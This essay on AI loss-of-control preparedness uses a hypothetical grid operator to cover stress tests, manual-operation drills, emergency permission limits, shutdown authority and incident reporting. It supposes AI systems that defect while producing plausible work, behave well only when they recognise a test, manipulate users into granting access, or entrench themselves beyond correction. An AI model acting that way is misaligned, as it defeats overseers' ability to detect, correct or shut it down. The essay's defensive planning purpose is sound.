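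Some US officials have already needed such a list in a simulated crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four tabletop exercises that the research organisation RAND ran in 2025. Fifty current and former officials and analysts played the president's senior security advisers. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in game time, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading worldwide. The players wanted to unplug the most vulnerable infrastructure, but they didn't know which infrastructure that was, so they used the government's general list of critical sectors.

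Making the list takes a few weeks of an analyst's time and the attention of the people who do the work. Its errors are usually omissions, because AI features arrive in routine software updates and contractors use AI without mentioning it. Payments or network traffic to AI services that no entry explains suggest that entries are missing. A supplier's outage tests the list with no extra effort. If the outage stops a function that the list shows as independent, the list is wrong.

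### Working back from loss of control

In an ordinary stress test, testers choose a shock and check whether the organisation would survive it. In a reverse stress test, they start from the organisation's failure and look for the smallest shock that would cause it. Britain's financial regulator began requiring banks to run reverse stress tests after the 2008 crisis, partly because banks had been choosing shocks they knew they could withstand.

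For the grid operator, failure means distrusting its AI systems but being unable to keep supplying power without them. If it can supply power with nine of the 12 functions, it needs 81 of its 120 trained staff. The smallest shock that could cause the failure therefore removes 40 people, a third of the staff. A severe epidemic could do that, but so could a bad flu season that keeps 15 people at home while a storm ties up another 25. If the operator considered the flu season or the storm alone, neither would look like a threat to control of AI.

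A shock is dangerous only if it lasts long enough for the AI systems to put themselves beyond correction. If they would need three weeks, a storm that occupies 25 people for four days is not enough. The test assumes that the systems would misbehave and have the access to do lasting harm, so it can estimate how large a dangerous shock would be, but not how probable the outcome is.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly works backwards, but for society as a whole. He wants experts to identify every scenario in which people could not regain control, then find measures that would make recovery possible, even if extremely costly. For example, he thinks people should keep the ability to shut down large power stations by a physical means that nobody can bypass through a network. He is unsure which organisation could manage such a large task, which would need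 constant revision. A single company's version is far smaller, and a few workshops would be enough for a first attempt.

The test doesn't work if managers define failure so extremely that only a far-fetched disaster could cause it. An assessor should be suspicious if the smallest shock that would cause failure is much worse than anything in the organisation's records, or if it stays the same for years while AI takes over more functions.

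### Three remedies for the grid operator

Normally, the operator can run all 12 functions by hand, which takes 108 people and leaves 12 spare. In a pandemic with 60 percent of staff available, it has 72 people and can run only eight of the nine functions it needs.

An absence rate of 40 percent is high but plausible. US government planners used that figure in 2006 for the worst weeks of a severe influenza pandemic. If absence instead matched the London hospital's average of about 9 percent early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the operator would have 109 people and could still run everything.

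The figure of eight also depends on everyone being able to work on any function. If each person has learned only one, about six of the ten people trained for each function are available, so the operator cannot fully staff any function. Teaching each person three functions, in four groups of 30, is enough to fix this. About 18 people in each group are then available and can run two functions, which brings the total back to eight.

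To close the remaining gap, the operator could train 60 more people. It could instead redesign four functions to run on simple fixed rules, with no AI and no extra staff, or arrange for a second AI supplier to take over four functions if the operator came to distrust the first.

| Remedy | Functions running with 60% of staff | With 40% of staff | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5 | Too few functions in either case |
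| Train 60 more people | 12 | 8 | Skills fade without practice |
| Redesign four functions | 12 | 9 | Loses the benefits of AI in those functions every day |
| Second AI supplier for four functions | 12, or 8 if both suppliers have the same fault | 9, or 5 | Fails when the fault is shared |

Training, redesign and a second supplier can each restore the 12 functions at the planned level of absence. If absence is higher than planned, training does worse than redesign because the additional trained people fall ill at the same rate as everyone else. A second supplier needs the fewest people and protects well against one company's outage or a dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic. But if there is an even chance that the two suppliers' models share the fault, the operator is equally likely to get 12 functions or eight. The average of ten is misleading because eight is too few.

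Based on these figures, the operator should first redesign the functions where AI adds least, then train each person in several functions. Adding a second supplier would also help, but it would not adequately replace either measure.

### Rehearsing without AI, then with AI that nobody trusts

Manual operation can work in a crisis. In December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the crews still knew how to use them.

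The first rehearsal should show whether the same is true of the grid operator. The operator switches off the AI systems, on a simulator at first, and picks 72 of the 120 people at random. They run what they can for two days while observers count the functions they keep running and the mistakes they make. This takes 144 working days, and a mistake on live equipment could also cut somebody's power.

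Managers can spoil such a drill by announcing the date and bringing in their best people, and staff can spoil it by consulting an AI tool on their phones. If the organisation does much better in the drill than it did in its last real outage, that suggests one of these has happened.

In the second rehearsal the AI systems stay on, but the organisers have secretly altered the reports from some of them, and staff have to decide which systems to keep using. This is closer to a real defection, since a misaligned system would go on producing plausible work. Observers should record how long staff take to find the altered systems and how many sound ones they switch off by mistake. With 72 people, the operator can replace any eight systems, so if two are faulty, it can still cope after mistakenly switching off six sound ones.

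Designing believable faults for a drill takes skilled people. If staff find every fault within the first hour, the faults were probably too obvious. The drill may also leave staff distrusting systems that work well, and a sign of this is that they override many more correct outputs in the following weeks. The drill tests only the staff. AI systems may recognise a test, so their good conduct during one is little evidence of how they would behave in a real crisis.

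The RAND games suggest that any rehearsal should include uncertainty about who is responsible. Players who blamed China wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan, while those who blamed a rogue AI wanted China's help in locking down networks, and they could not do both. Players found some measures worth taking in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. They also doubted that the government could shut down selected systems without shutting down all of them.

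In those games, the AI agents cause the crisis. Another RAND series starts with a pandemic. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a report with the same main title, describes ten exercises with 119 participants about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. In these exercises, the danger from AI is that people misuse the models. An organiser could combine the two scenarios by starting with a pandemic, sending home 40% of the players, and then introducing uncontrolled agents in the pandemic's third week. This would be much closer to the danger from an outside crisis and hardly more expensive to run.

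### Limits and expiry dates for emergency permissions

Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the access and permissions its task requires, and reviewing them at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. They would ban some uses entirely, such as direct control of nuclear weapons. They also warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access.

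Under this advice, a crisis should trigger a review because it changes the risk, but nobody has time for a review during a crisis. The organisation can do most of the work beforehand by drawing up a short list of permissions that managers may grant in an emergency. Each permission should have a ceiling (such as the largest payment an agent may make), an expiry date, and a named person outside the team who must approve any renewal.

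When a permission expires, the decision should return to a person. The system should not simply stop, because that could interrupt vital work. Expiry dates should also be staggered. If the grid operator grants 12 permissions on the same day for 30 days each, and a proper review takes half a day, one reviewer will face six days of work at once and will probably approve most of them without a proper review. If three permissions expired each week instead, the reviews would take a day and a half a week.

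The main drawback of these limits is that they make the systems less useful, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge, and the pressure to relax them is greatest in an emergency. Institutions can check whether the limits are holding by comparing the register of permissions with logs of what the systems actually did, and the number of permissions that lapsed with the number renewed. If none has ever lapsed, the expiry dates are not restricting the systems in practice.

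### Who may order a shutdown

Published safety frameworks largely do not specify how to do this. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers set up escalation protocols and train with them regularly, and warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

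Many companies base their thresholds on what a model can do. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) recommends that Chinese regulators require developers to commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model becomes dangerously capable. China already treats AI incidents as a possible source of catastrophe, like epidemics and natural disasters, but its preparations are underdeveloped, according to the paper. Capability thresholds would be an improvement, but an outside crisis would not trigger them, because the model's capabilities would stay the same. A plan for that case also needs a trigger based on response capacity, such as the number of available staff falling below 81.

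Gruetzemacher separates two kinds of shutdown. For accidental failures, in which systems interact too fast for people to follow, he proposes automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt stock trading or stop a nuclear reactor, to disconnect systems quickly and allow a fast restart. Against a system that is working to undermine control, he proposes deliberate steps of increasing severity, each authorised at a higher level than the last and kept in place until people verify that the threat is gone. The harm needed to justify a step should be roughly equal to the harm the step would do.

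In a general crisis, unfamiliar conditions might trip all 12 of the grid operator's automatic breakers in the same hour, but it has enough staff to replace only eight systems. The operator could let the first eight breakers trip automatically and require a person to decide whether to trip the rest. Gruetzemacher also wants a compromised breaker to disconnect its system by default, which is dangerous if no one can run the function by hand.

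Decisions that people must make require someone with the authority to be available. In the earlier example, three people who were each absent 40 percent of the time were all absent together 6.4 percent of the time. With five people, the figure is 1 percent. Requiring two people to agree guards against mistakes and stolen passwords, but with five people it raises the chance of a shortage to about 9 percent. Authorising eight people lowers that chance to below 1 percent. However, each additional person could be tricked or make a mistake, and all of them need practice.

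An unannounced call at three in the morning is an easy way to test the arrangements for ordering a shutdown. It often reveals that someone on the contact list has changed jobs, or that the order has to go through a messaging service that the shutdown would disable. In one of the RAND games, players pointed out that rogue agents would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so they asked for a separate trusted channel.

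Preparation also makes people more willing to use their authority. Leaders may wait too long to disconnect a network if they expect doing so to cause a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher therefore counts reserves of food, medicine and electricity as protection against AI as well, because they reduce the harm a shutdown would cause.

### Reserve teams

An organisation that has lost two fifths of its staff may need outside help. In *Case for emergency response teams*, Leech and Kulveit (2022) propose a reserve of 30 to 50 specialists who are more than 90 percent likely to be able to switch to a new emergency at two days' notice. A dormant institution would already have legal status, a bank account and managers, and somebody would watch for a trigger agreed in advance. Members would practise together for one or two weeks a year.

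The proposal came out of a volunteer research effort during COVID-19. Its organisers often needed project managers more than they needed researchers, and thought they would have done much better if the team had trained together beforehand.

The reserve would mostly give advice and do fast research, so it could help a government understand what was happening but could not run a grid. The crisis would also keep some reservists from coming. If a pandemic left only 60 percent of 50 reservists available, 30 would come, instead of the 45 expected at the promised rate of 90 percent.

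By October 2022 the organisers of an emergency team had seed funding and 50 candidates. In a comment on *catastrophe through chaos*, a forum post about AI risk, someone involved writes that the team was "almost founded". It depended on a grant from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt that November and never paid, and other funders declined to provide 200,000 to 500,000 dollars. An emergency team should already hold its funding when a crisis begins.

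### Reporting deadlines and the channel to Beijing

Two US states have set deadlines for AI developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours. Stix and colleagues note that the Californian law covers loss-of-control incidents.

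The difference could matter a great deal in the earlier example of a model that needs 20 days to make its position permanent. In ordinary times, staff find the model after six days. New York's deadline then falls on day 9, which leaves 11 days to act, while California's general deadline falls on day 21, a day too late. In the crisis, staff do not find the model until day 24. Neither deadline helps in that case, because both periods start when the developer learns of the incident and so do not speed up detection. A fault that spread as fast as the CrowdStrike update would be over or beyond control before any of these reports was due.

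The deadlines are upper limits, and a developer may report sooner. Reports are probably most valuable for letting officials see patterns across companies and prepare for the next incident. But the laws apply only to developers of the most advanced models, so a hospital or grid operator that notices its agents misbehaving has no duty under these laws to tell anyone.

A direct line between governments could be much faster. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents after a summit in Washington in September 2026 (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. Both governments also announced a further exchange on AI risks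 and benefits for November. Players in all four RAND games had wanted such a line to coordinate a response to a rogue AI.

The U.S.-China line for AI incidents was only a plan on 10 November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a way to send rapid warnings about serious incidents (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

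Those details matter more than the line itself. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise action, leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process". An earlier AI dialogue that opened in Geneva in 2024 did not continue after the US administration changed. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to get into the habit of talking before they need to.

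A hotline can also go unanswered when relations are at their worst. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. If the outside crisis were a conflict between the two countries, each might think the other's warning about a runaway AI was a trick. Regular test calls between named officials who have the authority to act would make that less likely.

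### Whether preparation is worth its cost

Reducing dependence on AI is expensive, and the benefit may never come. The grid operator could keep its staff in practice by running one function by hand at all times, in rotation. This would occupy nine people all year and give each of the 120 staff nearly four weeks of practice. At 100,000 dollars a person, it would cost 900,000 dollars a year. If the practice would save the operator 30 million dollars in a severe crisis that comes once in 50 years, its average benefit is only 600,000 dollars a year.

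The programme pays for itself if we also count ordinary outages. If an AI supplier fails once every five years and the practice saves 2 million dollars each time, that adds an average of 400,000 dollars a year. These figures are invented, but most of the return an operator can count on will come from small failures unrelated to misalignment. In a blackout, customers could lose many times more than the operator, which is a reason for regulators to require more preparation than companies would choose.

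A second objection is that manual skills decay too fast for training to be much use, but some decay faster than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying skills had held up fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without automation. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI assistance. When working without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations before it was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards. Other changes at the centres may have contributed, but the comparison suggests that skill can slip within months.

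If a quarter of the grid operator's trained staff had lost the necessary skill, 54 capable people would be available in the pandemic, enough to run only six functions. A register of certificates would still list 120 trained staff. The objection is therefore strong against one-off training but much weaker against regular practice, especially practice in judging a situation without the machine's help.

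The hardest objection to switching off AI systems is that defence may need them. In every RAND game, at least some players thought only AI-enabled defences could cope with AI-enabled attacks. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends integrating AI responsibly into cyber defences, strengthening infrastructure and running more wargames. An organisation that switched off every AI system could give an advantage to human attackers who still used theirs.

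This is a reason to decide in advance which systems to switch off last. A defensive tool that can flag suspicious activity but not change anything is much safer to keep running than an agent with authority over accounts. It would also help if the tool used a different model from the systems it watches. Even with both precautions, the tool could still share a fault with those systems, so the second rehearsal should include the defensive tools too.

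Others doubt that a sudden crisis is the right thing to plan for. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually in most cases and recommends watching for early signs. This approach competes with the steps above mainly for money and attention. The two are otherwise compatible, because an organisation that updates its list of dependent functions each year can also see gradual changes in that list.

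In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for putting resilience first. They argue that people disagree too deeply about AI's future to rely on any one forecast, so governments should prefer policies that help whichever forecast is right. They recommend incident reporting, stronger institutions and help for defenders who want to use AI. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because that would create single points of failure. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) also calls for making resilience and risk management central to national AI strategy.

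Narayanan and Kapoor think a hidden misaligned system is an unlikely danger. They expect AI to spread slowly through high-stakes work, and organisations to trust a system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. An emergency can cut that trial period short, as happened at YouTube in March 2020. Adoption is also not always slow, as the Pentagon's reliance on Claude showed.

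These objections weaken their policy less than they weaken their forecast. Manual skills and simpler functions are useful whether an AI system has defected, broken down or lost its connection, so people who disagree about misalignment can agree to pay for them. But an outside crisis draws on the same reserves. The grid operator's 12 spare staff look like a margin for an AI failure, but the pandemic takes 48 people before any AI system fails. To have 108 people left at that point, the operator has to start with 180.
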